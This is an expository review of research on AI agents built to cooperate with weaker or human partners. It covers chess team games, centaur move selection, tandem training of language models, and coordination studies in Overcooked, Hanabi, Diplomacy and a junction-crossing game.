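The look-ahead agent works out what its partner and opponents are likely to do next. In the coin-toss game, it considers the opponents' reply and its own team's following move. A senior or a junior could make either of them, which gives four equally likely cases. For each of five candidate moves *m*, the agent uses models of the other players to predict what would happen, and calculates

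score(m) = ¼ [w(m, SS) + w(m, SJ) + w(m, JS) + w(m, JJ)].

For example, w(m, SJ) is the chance of winning if the opposing senior replies and the agent's own junior then moves. A shallow version of Leela estimates these chances, and the agent plays the move with the highest score. In hand and brain, the agent does the calculation from the b5 example for every type of piece.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the senior or the junior makes the team's next move. One option for the current move gives an 80% chance of winning if the senior plays next, but only 40% if the junior does. Another gives 70% and 66%. Leela would choose the first option, because it evaluates moves as if it will play all the remaining ones itself. But the first option gives an average chance of winning of 60%, and the second gives 68%.

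The retrained agent is Leela fine-tuned on 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia. Its value output is trained on the results of games in which Maia chose some of the moves, so it no longer assumes perfect play after every move. Hamade and colleagues repeated the training eight times for the coin-toss game, and the agents scored between 53.5% and 56%, so a lucky training run does not explain the agent's success.

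### Worse at chess, better in a team

The table shows each senior's score against Leela in team games, where Maia 1100 was the junior on both teams, and in ordinary chess. The teams played two games with each sequence of coin tosses, swapping colours for the second, so that neither team could profit from lucky tosses.

| Senior | Coin-toss game | Ordinary chess, coin-toss version | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess, hand-and-brain version |
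|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 0.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead agent | 66.5% | 14.0% | 56.5% | Names only pieces |
| Retrained agent | 55.0% | 12.5% | 55.0% | 4.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three agents were better partners for Maia than Leela was, and the standard errors of their team scores were about half a percentage point. (Elsewhere the paper gives 55% and 56% for the look-ahead and retrained agents in hand and brain, which doesn't change the conclusion.) The look-ahead agent's 66.5% corresponds to a lead of about 120 rating points, although in ordinary chess it performed about 315 points below Leela. The tree agent lost almost every ordinary game against Leela, yet it was the best brain.

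The last row suggests that being weak or resembling its teammate isn't enough to make an engine a good partner. As the senior partner to another Maia, Maia lost heavily in both games. In hand and brain, it did even worse than Maia choosing its own moves without a brain, which scored 40% against a team of Leela and Maia. A human-like brain probably restricts the hand's choice without adding better judgement. The successful agents predict or adapt to a weak player's moves, but they also choose better moves than that player would.

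Training an agent to be stronger can also make it less compatible with its partner. The retrained agent normally learns to predict both Leela's and Maia's moves in the mixed games. A variant that learned to predict only Leela's moves was much stronger in ordinary chess, where it scored 36.5% against Leela, but it scored only 52% in the coin-toss game.

These results don't show synergy, because no mixed team had to outperform a superhuman engine playing alone. The team games compare one senior with another, and the rules require each to play with a junior. The findings therefore apply when the weaker partner has to take part, as a driver or a student does, but not when the AI could do the whole job.

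### Helping a partner or tricking an opponent

A senior that understands weak players can make its junior partner's moves easier or set traps for the opposing junior. Hamade and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by measuring how many percentage points each move took off the player's chance of winning, according to Leela.

The look-ahead agent lost an average of 1.37 points per move in its games, compared with 1.16 for the opposing Leela. Its junior lost an average of 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for the opposing junior. The agent's own moves were therefore 0.21 points worse than Leela's on average, but its junior's moves were 0.84 points better than the opposing junior's, even though the two juniors were identical.

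To measure traps, Hamade and colleagues compared the opposing junior's mistakes immediately after the senior's moves with its mistakes after the other junior's moves. The look-ahead agent's moves increased the opposing junior's loss by 1.38 points, the tree agent's by 0.54 and the retrained agent's by 0.25. Leela's moves had no such effect.

They also built two restricted versions of the look-ahead agent, and both scored below the full agent's 66.5%. One looked only as far as the opponents' reply, so it could set traps but couldn't plan for its partner. It scored 62.5%. The other assumed that Leela would always make the opponents' reply, so it had no reason to set traps and concentrated on its partner's next move. It scored 57%.

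Most partnerships outside games have no weak opponent to trap, so the 57% result better reflects what an engine achieves by helping its partner. It corresponds to a lead of about 50 rating points, less than half the full agent's lead. The 50-point gain is well outside the margin of error, though some of this agent's moves may have trapped the opposing junior by accident.

The other two agents rely more on effects that build up over many moves. Even when no senior had made either of the previous two moves, the tree agent's junior lost 0.56 points less per move than the opposing junior, and the retrained agent's junior lost 0.37 points less. These agents seem to steer the game towards positions that suit their own team. The look-ahead agent had no such long-term benefit, which is unsurprising because it plans only two plies ahead.

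In hand and brain, the tree agent had the highest score, even though its choice of piece made Maia's moves slightly worse on average, by about 0.2 points, than the moves Maia would have chosen without a brain. Part of its advantage came from larger mistakes by the opponents. When it steered Maia to a different piece and Maia found the intended move, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 when Leela did the same. Only the look-ahead agent improved its own hand's moves, by about 0.3 points. A high team score is therefore weak evidence that the junior played better.

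### A partner the engine was not built for

So far, each agent had prepared for the exact junior it played with. The look-ahead agent even had perfect models of every player in the game, because it could run the same Maia and Leela programs, but no engine will have a perfect model of a human partner.

Hamade and colleagues first changed the junior's level. They built another set of seniors for Maia 1900 and swapped the partners. Leela was still the opposing senior.

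| Game and senior | Built for Maia 1100, playing with Maia 1900 | Built for Maia 1900, playing with Maia 1100 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, tree agent | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Coin toss, look-ahead agent | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| Coin toss, retrained agent | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Hand and brain, tree agent | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| Hand and brain, look-ahead agent | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| Hand and brain, retrained agent | 37.5% | 54.0% |

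Every senior built for the stronger junior also beat Leela when playing with the weaker one, but half of those built for the weaker junior, Maia 1100, lost to Leela when playing with the stronger one. Hamade and colleagues suggest that seniors built for Maia 1100 take more risks to exploit its errors, and that these risks backfire when a better player doesn't make those errors. If so, an engine that is unsure of the players' level should probably assume they are somewhat stronger than they seem.

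In the next test, the look-ahead agent gained a small advantage with only a rough model of its partner. The partners were models of 23 individual Lichess players rated between 1400 and 1900. The agent had no access to these models and instead used the general Maia network nearest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%. It beat Leela by a statistically significant margin with 18 of the 23 partners, and the other five results were inconclusive.

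The look-ahead agent did much better with a precise model of its partner. In a smaller experiment with models of two players, it scored 57% and 53% when it relied on Maia 1900, but 68% and 66.5% when it used the right personal model. The tree agent didn't benefit in the same way, and its score with one of the players fell from 52% to 46.5%. Better models of individuals may therefore help some kinds of partner-aware engine a great deal, and methods that need only 20 games from a player could make such models practical.

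The agents failed when paired with a different junior. Hamade and colleagues weakened Stockfish until it was about as strong as Maia 1100, then gave it to both teams. The look-ahead and retrained agents built for Maia each scored 44% with it. A look-ahead agent built for the weakened Stockfish scored 55% with it, but 43.5% with Maia. Since the two juniors were about equally strong, building a senior to suit its partner's rating is not enough. It also has to suit the kind of mistakes the partner makes.

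Human partners probably fall between these cases. They choose Maia's top move only about half the time, but their mistakes are far more like Maia's than Stockfish's. The 23 personal models are a fairly easy test because they are fine-tuned versions of Maia and may share tendencies with it that real people don't have. People can also learn their partner's style during a game, or lose confidence in it, and none of the simulated partners could do either.

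### Choosing whose move to play

In the team games, luck or the rules determine what the junior contributes. *Modeling the Centaur* instead studies teams that can choose between their members' moves. The inspiration was a series of "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, in which a person and a program could enter together as a "centaur" and the person made the final decisions. Centaurs consistently took first place even though chess programs were already superhuman. The human players said it helped to know where the program was better than they were and where it was worse.

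In the simulated version, Maia 1900 took the place of the person and a Leela network without search was its partner. The team played any move they both chose, and a manager picked between their moves when they disagreed. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish that searched only one ply.

| Player or manager | Team's score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
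| Stockfish as manager, searching one ply | 47.8% |
| Stockfish as manager, best result at any depth | 50.1% |
| Manager trained on the team's results | 54.4% |
| Oracle that simulates the rest of the game | 79.9% |

The teams with a manager did better than either member alone, which meets the standard for synergy, though the person was simulated. Picking between the two members at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so diversity alone was not enough for synergy.

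Making the Stockfish manager stronger helped surprisingly little. At a depth of 15 plies, it would have scored 94% against the same opponent by playing its own moves, but the team it managed did not score much above 50%. It evaluated each move as if a player of its own strength would continue the game, although Maia and Leela would be the ones playing. *Modeling the Centaur* calls this a "curse of knowledge". The same mistake makes Leela a poor senior in the coin-toss game.

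The trained manager learned from the team's own results. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed during training, the program played out the game from both moves and recorded which turned out better for the team. The manager was given only the position, so it had to choose a team member without knowing which move either would play. An analysis of its network found that it attended more to pieces under attack, but found no sign that it was predicting Maia's or Leela's moves. It seems to have learned which positions suited each player.

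The oracle's 79.9% suggests much better teamwork is possible, but it is not a realistic target because the oracle knew exactly how the opponent would reply and could simulate the rest of the game after each move. Some of its advantage therefore came from knowing the opponent, as it did for the agents that set traps in the coin-toss game. The trained manager also practised against the same opponent it later faced.

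These gains faded as the team became less equal. The experiment paired the same Maia with three stronger versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. Both the trained manager and a Stockfish manager improved on Leela alone with the weakest of the three versions, but neither did with the other two. The oracle still found useful moves by Maia, but only rarely, and the other managers could not tell when to choose them. This is discouraging for a club player who teams up with a modern engine, since the gap between them is much larger than the one between Maia and a Leela network without search.

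Real centaurs could do more than choose between two finished moves. They could also ask the program about particular lines or change its settings. Ciancarini and Pareschi report tournament evidence that once people have strong engines, their ordinary playing strength predicts success less well, and their skill in selecting and configuring the engines matters more.

### From chess moves to words

Researchers have since used the coin-toss game to train language models, which can also produce correct solutions that a weaker partner can't continue. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had a senior and a junior model write solutions to school mathematics problems together, with a coin toss deciding which model wrote each word. They trained only the senior, rewarding it when the joint solution reached the right answer.

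At the start, the senior solved 39% of the test problems on its own and the junior solved 24%. The senior used a special notation for calculations in 99% of its answers, and the junior did not use it. After 20 training updates, the notation had disappeared and the senior's accuracy had fallen to 33%. When West and colleagues trained the senior on solutions it had written alone, it still used the notation in 99% of its answers, so working with the junior must have caused the change.

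This may be imitation more than adjustment to a partner, because the main experiments also trained the senior to reproduce the junior's words in successful solutions. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by training the senior only on its own words. The junior was a frozen copy of the model the senior started from, and the problems came from mathematics competitions.

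They then had the two models take turns writing whole steps of a solution, and measured the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts. A senior with ordinary training solved 55.6% alone and 52.4% with the junior, keeping 94.3% of its solo performance. The senior with tandem training solved 54.9% alone and 54.7% with the junior, keeping 99.8%. A senior trained with a strong penalty for departing from the junior's word choices did worse. It kept 98% of its solo performance, but solved only 50.2% alone. As when Maia was the senior, resembling the partner did not make up for weaker play.

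These results suggest that the idea behind skill-compatibility applies beyond chess, though they come from models working with other models. Jiao and colleagues note that a successful handover doesn't prove that the junior understood the senior's reasoning, since the junior might have corrected errors or worked out the answer partly on its own. They would like to train seniors with juniors that match particular levels of human skill, but language models have no well-calibrated equivalent of Maia.

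### When people share the moves

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) paired 21 members of a local chess club, rated from 400 to 2200 online, with a version of the chess engine Maia set to 1500. Each pair played one full game of hand and brain against a Chess.com bot rated close to the human player. Before every move, the player could choose to be the hand or the brain. The players knew that their partner was an AI but not how strong it was.

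The teams won 13 games, drew four and lost four, a score of 71%. With so few games, the margin of error is about 17 points either way. The result doesn't show that Maia helped, because the players didn't also face the same bots without it. Maia was far stronger than the weakest players and far weaker than the strongest, so its effect probably varied a lot.

The players' opinions of the partnership were lukewarm. On scales from 0 to 6, they gave an average of 3.0 for trust, 2.7 for satisfaction and 2.4 for team cohesion. Winners gave higher ratings on every scale, but the difference was statistically significant only for cohesion. One player described Maia's moves as "either reasonable or really, really stupid". Another was convinced that it was playing badly on purpose. Others assumed that a puzzling choice reflected something they had missed.

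Maia's human-like moves evidently did not make its plans clear. As the brain, Maia could name only a type of piece, and the player had to guess the plan behind it. Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, an account of the first eight players, gives three reasons they didn't feel part of a team: their plans often differed from Maia's, Maia gave them no feedback, and choosing a role on every move was tiring.

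Players often chose to be the hand when they had too many options and wanted Maia to narrow them down. They chose to be the brain when they had a plan or wanted to prevent a blunder, for example by naming a piece that Maia could not easily lose. Some used obvious positions to test Maia, such as checking whether it would name a piece under attack. Players were informally predicting their partner's errors and leaving less room for them, as the look-ahead agent does by calculation.

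Players changed roles on 405 of 1,167 moves, and the moves that followed a change were worse, with an average loss of 79 centipawns compared with 60 when they kept the same role. After allowing for differences between players, Nargund and colleagues estimate that the loss was 29% higher after a change. Players may have switched when they were already confused, so this doesn't prove that switching caused the errors. The first eight players seemed to switch more in complex positions, but the analysis of all 21 found no significant difference in how critical the positions were beforehand.

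The experiment had no group that played with Leela or with a skill-compatible engine, so it cannot show whether either would have been a better partner than Maia. Hamade and colleagues proposed testing their agents with human players next, but no published study seems to have done so. Such a test would need many more games. If allowing for a human partner raised a team's score from 50% to 57%, the score reached by the version of the look-ahead agent that concentrated on helping, detecting the difference reliably would take about 200 games. Detecting a rise to 53.3%, the median score with the 23 personal models, would take about 900.

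## Do human-like partners do better in Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy?

The skill-compatible chess agents have played only with simulated partners, but in other games researchers have paired hundreds of people with different kinds of AI partner. These experiments help separate three reasons why an agent might suit a person. It could imitate people, as Maia does. It could model people, predicting what they will do and choosing a good response, as the look-ahead chess agent does with Maia. Or it could play well with many kinds of partner, including people, without having learned anything specific to people.

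### Why agents trained together are bad with strangers

Much of this research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players each control a cook in a small kitchen. Together they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and carry it on a dish to the serving counter. Both receive the same reward for each soup either one delivers.

Self-play made AlphaZero superhuman, but it works less well in cooperative games. It trains a program to assume perfect play, which is safe against a weak opponent but not with a weak partner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) show this with two small examples in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the program chooses a branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses a branch worth 8 because it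 expects its partner to find the right move, but the human makes a mistake and they both get 1, the worst possible result.

Agents that train together also settle on conventions, ways of coordinating that work only if both sides follow them. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) use a game in which two agents, red and blue, score by standing on different green squares, one at the top of a grid and one at the bottom. Red can go up and blue down, or the other way round. Once a pair finds either solution in self-play, neither agent gains by trying the other, so they stop exploring. If each training run settles on a solution at random, two agents from separate runs will head for the same square half the time, even though each plays perfectly with the partner it trained with.

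### Training with a model of a person

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. For each kitchen, they used behavioural cloning to make two models of human play. They trained an agent to play with one model through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the score, and used the other model as a simulated partner in the tests.

Agents trained by self-play, or in a population of agents that learned together, did very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the simulated partner. The agent trained with the human model did much better with that partner. Carroll and colleagues also tried the human model itself as the teammate, and it mostly did better than the self-play and population agents but worse than the agent trained with it. At least in simulation, an agent that responds well to people therefore seems to be a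 better partner than one that copies them.

They then recruited 60 people and assigned each one kind of agent for all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best in two. In some kitchens, its teams outscored pairs of people. Its overall lead was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned how the self-play agents behaved and worked around them. For example, a self-play agent would keep colliding with a person on a circular route until the person gave way. When carrying onions, the agent trained with the human model tended to go whichever way the person went.

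An inaccurate human model can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues built a planning program that computed its actions from a prediction of its partner's. It did well when the prediction came from an exact copy of the simulated partner, but when it came from the other human model, the two cooks could get stuck in a loop, and the score fell sharply. Similarly, the look-ahead chess agent lost its advantage when its partner made a different kind of mistake.

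These results suggest that modelling people helps, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation. A cloned partner behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it encounters a wider range of situations. That variety might explain the benefit, whether or not the partner resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because training in a population should also make an agent more robust, yet the population-trained agents had failed with people too.

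### Varied partners without human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, point out that agents in such a population tend to become alike because they all learn to play with one another. They instead trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each could settle on its own conventions, and saved three copies of each: one from the start of training, one from when it reached half its final score, and one from the end. They then trained a new agent with all 96 copies. The copies never changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them. Strouse and colleagues call this method Fictitious Co-Play.

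In an Overcooked experiment, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which was trained without human data, delivered the most soup. People also preferred it to every alternative, including an agent that had trained with a model of human play.

Most of the benefit came from including weak partners. With a simulated human partner, the agent's team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, but 4.7 when Strouse and colleagues left the two earlier copies of each partner out of its training. With a partner that had learned nothing, the average fell from 8.6 to 1.0. Leaving out the earlier copies also significantly lowered scores with people. Human players stood still much of the time, which is normal for half-trained agents but not for expert ones, so an agent trained only with experts has no experience of a partner who stands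 in the way.

This result makes the rival explanation much more plausible, but it does not show that human data are useless, because the human model in the comparison was poor. It had learned from half the data from just five games per kitchen. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by training with several human models instead of one.

In the same experiment, the agent trained with the human model did not deliver significantly more soup than the agent from the population that learned together, but people preferred it as a partner. Training with a human model may make an agent more pleasant to play with even when it doesn't improve the team's score.

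People also differ in their conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested CoMeDi, an agent trained on several deliberately different conventions. The paper reports that nearly half of 5,000 situations the agent met while playing with people matched one particular convention with a probability above 50%. In one kitchen, the agent's average score with 25 people was higher than the average with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

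Training with a population of partners prepares an agent only for the kinds of variety in that population. If every partner tries to maximise the same score, the agent never learns that a person might want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions to the pot anyway, which made the soup worthless. A model trained on games played by people with that preference might have predicted it.

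The agents can also be inflexible about who does which job. *PopGen* (2026) paired several agents with simulated partners that would fetch dishes and serve soup but never put an onion in the pot. A self-play agent put in no onions either, so the team delivered nothing. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also did little when its partner was already doing the serving. An agent trained with a population designed to be more varied switched jobs and added about five onions per game. It is not yet known whether people would notice the same improvement.

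### Varied kitchens as well as varied partners

Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained to work in arbitrary kitchens might have to learn the same general habits as people, because conventions tied to one floor plan would no longer work. Jha and colleagues tested this idea six years later with a program that generates solvable kitchens at random. Their agent trained in these kitchens with only a copy of itself and no human data.

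The agent then played with 80 people in two difficult kitchens it had never encountered. It scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents trained in those kitchens, but lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions. People still rated the agent more highly than E3T, and the difference was statistically significant for a version that received some extra training in the test kitchen.

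Jha and colleagues found that their agent collided with people less often than the other agents did. They think it sometimes lost points by getting out of the way or by going along with a person's inefficient plan. An agent that optimises the score more aggressively might deliver more soup but be a more annoying partner.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with copies of other agents at different stages of learning, as in Fictitious Co-Play, but in randomly generated kitchens. The agent also learned to predict the kitchen's state one step later. Because that state depends on both players' actions, the agent had to anticipate its partner to predict it accurately.

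In games with 73 people, this agent scored higher than five alternatives, including Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and Jha and colleagues' agent. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The researchers could use the agent's internal calculations to estimate how well trained its AI partner was, and the estimates became more accurate as the game went on. Estimates for human partners loosely matched the experience those people reported.

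The agent also acted on this information. In one situation, the upper pot needs one more onion and the pot on the right needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the pot on the right, which is closer, because the partner can be expected to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. The look-ahead chess agent makes the same kind of allowance for Maia, but the Overcooked agent works out its partner's level during the game.

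An agent can therefore learn to model a partner without human data, by training with varied partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports that varied, imperfect training partners helped in games with 40 people. But in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people played only with agents that hadn't trained on human data. The recent results show how well an agent can do without such data, but not how much a good human model would add.

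### Score and preference in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game where players build five coloured piles, each in order from 1 to 5. They can see their partner's cards but not their own, which they learn about from a limited supply of hints that each reveal a colour or a number. A perfect score is 25, and the game ends early if the team plays three cards wrongly.

Hanabi players have so few ways to communicate that they give hints extra meanings. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that trained together and learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play, which a person would have no way of knowing.

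In 2021, Siu, Peña and other researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared two AI partners for human players in Hanabi. SmartBot followed rules that its programmer wrote by hand, using common human conventions. Other-Play learned by a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on the reasons for such preferences. Each of 241 people played four games with one agent and four with another, out of eight agents in total. After each group of four games, they rated their partner's teamwork, trustworthiness, predictability and other qualities, and the researchers combined the answers into one rating.

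The team's score was only weakly correlated with this rating (0.35), and the correlation fell to 0.20 when Siu and colleagues left out an agent that played at random. At 0.20, differences in score account for only about 4% of the variation in ratings.

Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained with off-belief learning. The simplest of these agents takes hints literally. The next one assumes that its partner plays like the simplest one, and so on. None of them learned from human games, so an agent can be a welcome partner without copying human conventions. It may be enough to avoid conventions that people can't guess.

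People rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly, so the larger experiment did not reproduce the strong preference for the rule-based agent over the learned one. Other-Play was the best of the eight agents at playing with unfamiliar AI agents, but people gave it low ratings. Siu and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well an agent played with unfamiliar AI agents and how people rated it, once they excluded the random agent.

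Obvious mistakes may explain part of the difference. People could press a button whenever their partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the card was already known to be unplayable. Other-Play made this mistake more often than most of the other agents. Siu and colleagues also estimate that an agent's rating would fall by 9 points out of 35 if it discarded known-playable cards on 1% more of its turns. This is an extrapolation, because no agent except the random one made that mistake on more than about 0.5% of turns.

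Siu and colleagues conclude that several measures computed from games between AI agents predict people's ratings better than the team's actual score does. One such measure is how closely an agent's actions depend on its partner's previous action. This conclusion needs caution because each measure has only one value per agent, which makes seven values excluding the random agent. Anything the popular agents happen to have in common would correlate with the ratings.

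The experiment included no agent trained to imitate people, because the developers of such agents had not released them. One of these agents was trained with reinforcement learning while staying close to a human policy, and its developers had reported some of the best results with human partners. The experiment therefore could not make the comparison that would be most informative about human-likeness.

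*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. In the study, 94 students each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent whose rules came from human play, and two with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. The students rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 6. The human partner averaged 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learning agent 2.4.

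The students found out whether their partner was a person or a program just before giving their ratings. This may have affected the small gap between the person and the rule-based agent, but it can't easily explain the much larger gap between the two programs. That gap may be due to the rule-based agent's human-like style, or to the learning agent having trained with a single partner, since such agents usually make more mistakes with other partners.

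### Winning support in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. All units are equally strong, so a player usually needs support from a second unit, often a rival's, to take a defended territory. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn. In "no-press" Diplomacy, they can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their orders.

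An agent therefore has to understand how people decide whom to trust. A player may support a neighbour hoping for a favour in return, or hold back from an easy attack fearing retaliation. A player who doesn't share these expectations may miss an offer of help or provoke others into an alliance against them. In a two-player game such as chess, perfect play is safe against any opponent, but in seven-player Diplomacy, even a strategy that works perfectly when everyone uses it can fail if the other six players follow different conventions.

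In 2021, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a Diplomacy agent entirely by self-play. The method produced superhuman play in a two-player version of the game, but in the seven-player version the agent's strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games.

Their next agent, Diplodocus, combined self-play with human data. As in the chess and Go experiments, KL-regularised search kept its choices close to human play. During training, Diplodocus predicted that the other players would stay fairly close to human habits and searched for a strong response.

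In 2022, two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game no-press Diplomacy tournament with 62 people, who ranged from beginners to experts. Both versions had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. They ranked first and third by Elo rating.

Cicero, which Meta announced the same year, plays the full game with negotiation. It predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversation, plans its own orders, and uses a language model to write messages that fit the plan. It played 40 games in an anonymous online league, where it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

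Imitation alone would be risky in a game with conversation, such as Diplomacy. When one player thanks another for agreeing to leave a territory, the second player usually has agreed. A model that only copies people may learn this pattern and leave a territory whenever someone thanks it for agreeing to, even if it never agreed. Cicero also plans, so it can reject such a move if the result would be bad.

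Both agents' results are strong evidence that an agent can combine a model of human behaviour with its own search for good moves. They are weaker evidence about whether such an agent is a good partner, because players win at Diplomacy partly by cooperating and partly by exploiting their rivals, and a high score does not show how much each contributed.

### Learning the rules of giving way

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler mixture of cooperation and competition. One player controls a pedestrian and the other controls a car, and both want to cross the same junction first. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gains 50 points. If they collide, the car's player ends with −100 points and the pedestrian's player with −150.

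The researchers collected 3,456 interactions between pairs of people, drawn from 96 participants, and compared the successful ones with the failures. Three features distinguished them:

- The outcome became predictable early. Yang and colleagues measured this with entropy, −Σ p ln p, where the p's are the probabilities of the possible outcomes. If either player is equally likely to cross first and a collision is impossible, the entropy is 0.69. If one player has a 95% chance, it is 0.20.
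- One player claimed priority and the other yielded. Both pushing ahead led to collisions, and both holding back wasted time.
- The players took account of who had the advantage. The one with the better starting position and speed usually went first, though the car had an edge because a collision cost it less.

Yang and colleagues first tested five language models on 6,924 recorded moments from the human games. Given only a description of the task, most of the models took more risks than people. Telling them to avoid collisions made them too timid. Giving them the three principles worked better. Three of the models then had a lower predicted risk of collision than people and still crossed first about as often.

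For real-time games with people, the researchers used the language models to train smaller, faster ones. The model with the social norms scored nearly four times as much in total as a baseline strategy, and 43% more than human pairs. The fourfold figure is hard to interpret because a collision loses the players so many points that a moderate difference in collision rates can produce a large ratio between scores. For example, if a pair averaged 110 points when they avoided a collision, raising the collision rate from 5% to 20% would cut their overall average from 92 points to 38.

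The lead over human pairs rules out simple imitation as the explanation. Behavioural cloning learns from good and bad interactions alike, whereas Yang and colleagues looked for what made the successful ones work.

### Imitating, modelling or tolerating?

The experiments support different explanations:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues: training with a human model raised scores | Modelling people or tolerating varied partners |
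| Strouse and colleagues: a varied population raised scores and was popular | Tolerating varied partners |
| Strouse and colleagues: people preferred the agent trained with a human model to an agent with similar scores | Modelling people, as a way to be liked |
| Jha and colleagues: varied kitchens improved scores and ratings | Tolerating varied partners, learned without meeting any |
| Zhang and colleagues: varied partners and kitchens did best | Tolerating varied partners, partly by modelling each one |
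| Siu and colleagues: ratings depended little on the score | None of the three directly, but avoiding obvious mistakes and obscure conventions seems to help |
| Attig and colleagues: students preferred rules derived from human play | Imitating people, but only weakly |
| Diplodocus and Cicero: high scores among human players | Modelling people |
| Yang and colleagues: explicit norms improved coordination | Modelling what successful people do |

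Imitation has the least support, although few of these experiments gave people an agent that simply imitated human play. Whether an agent should model people or learn to tolerate varied partners may depend on the game. A cook in Overcooked can go clockwise or anticlockwise and use one pot or the other, and a varied population of training partners can cover many such choices. Diplomacy has far more possible conventions, and an agent that explores without human data is unlikely to find the ones people use.

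## What advice helps a player who must carry on alone?

In the chess team games, the strong partner kept making moves, but an adviser suggests a move and then leaves the person to play on alone. It therefore matters even more whether the person can find the follow-up.

Suppose a player has two promising moves. Move A is worth 0.80 if the player follows it up correctly and 0.30 if not. Players at this level find the follow-up 30% of the time, so A is worth 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.45 for this player. Move B is simpler, and is worth 0.65 with best play and 0.60 for this player. Stockfish would recommend A, but B is better advice unless the player would find A's follow-up more than 60% of the time.

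### Valuing a move by what the player will do next

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, turn this idea into a general method. It needs a human policy π(a|s), which gives the probability that a player of some rating makes move *a* in position *s*. It also needs a human value function V(s), the expected result from *s* if people of that rating make all the remaining moves. Q(s,a) is the expected result if the player makes move *a* now and play then continues in the same way. The value of a position is the average over the moves the player might choose:

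V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a).

The gain from replacing the player's choice with move *a* is

Δ(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

A perfect player always picks a move with the highest Q, so no advice can produce a positive gain. A person sometimes picks worse moves, which pulls V below the highest Q. The difference shows how much good advice could help in that position. In the example, suppose that the player would choose A 20% of the time, B 30% of the time and something else otherwise. Then V is 0.47, and the gains are:

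| Move | Value with best play | Value in this player's hands | Chance the player chooses it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 20% | −0.02 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 30% | +0.13 |
| Other moves, on average | 0.50 | 0.40 | 50% | −0.07 |

Recommending A would leave this player slightly worse off than saying nothing. Imitating the player would not produce the best advice either, since they would not usually play B. The assistant instead uses the human-like model to forecast the rest of the game, then looks for the move with the best forecast.

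If the assistant can intervene only once in a game and the model is accurate, choosing the move with the highest Q is optimal, because the player will make all the later moves, as Q assumes. The best time to intervene is at the position with the largest gain, but in a live game the assistant doesn't know which positions are still to come. It has to decide whether to intervene now or wait for a better opportunity, which is an optimal stopping problem.

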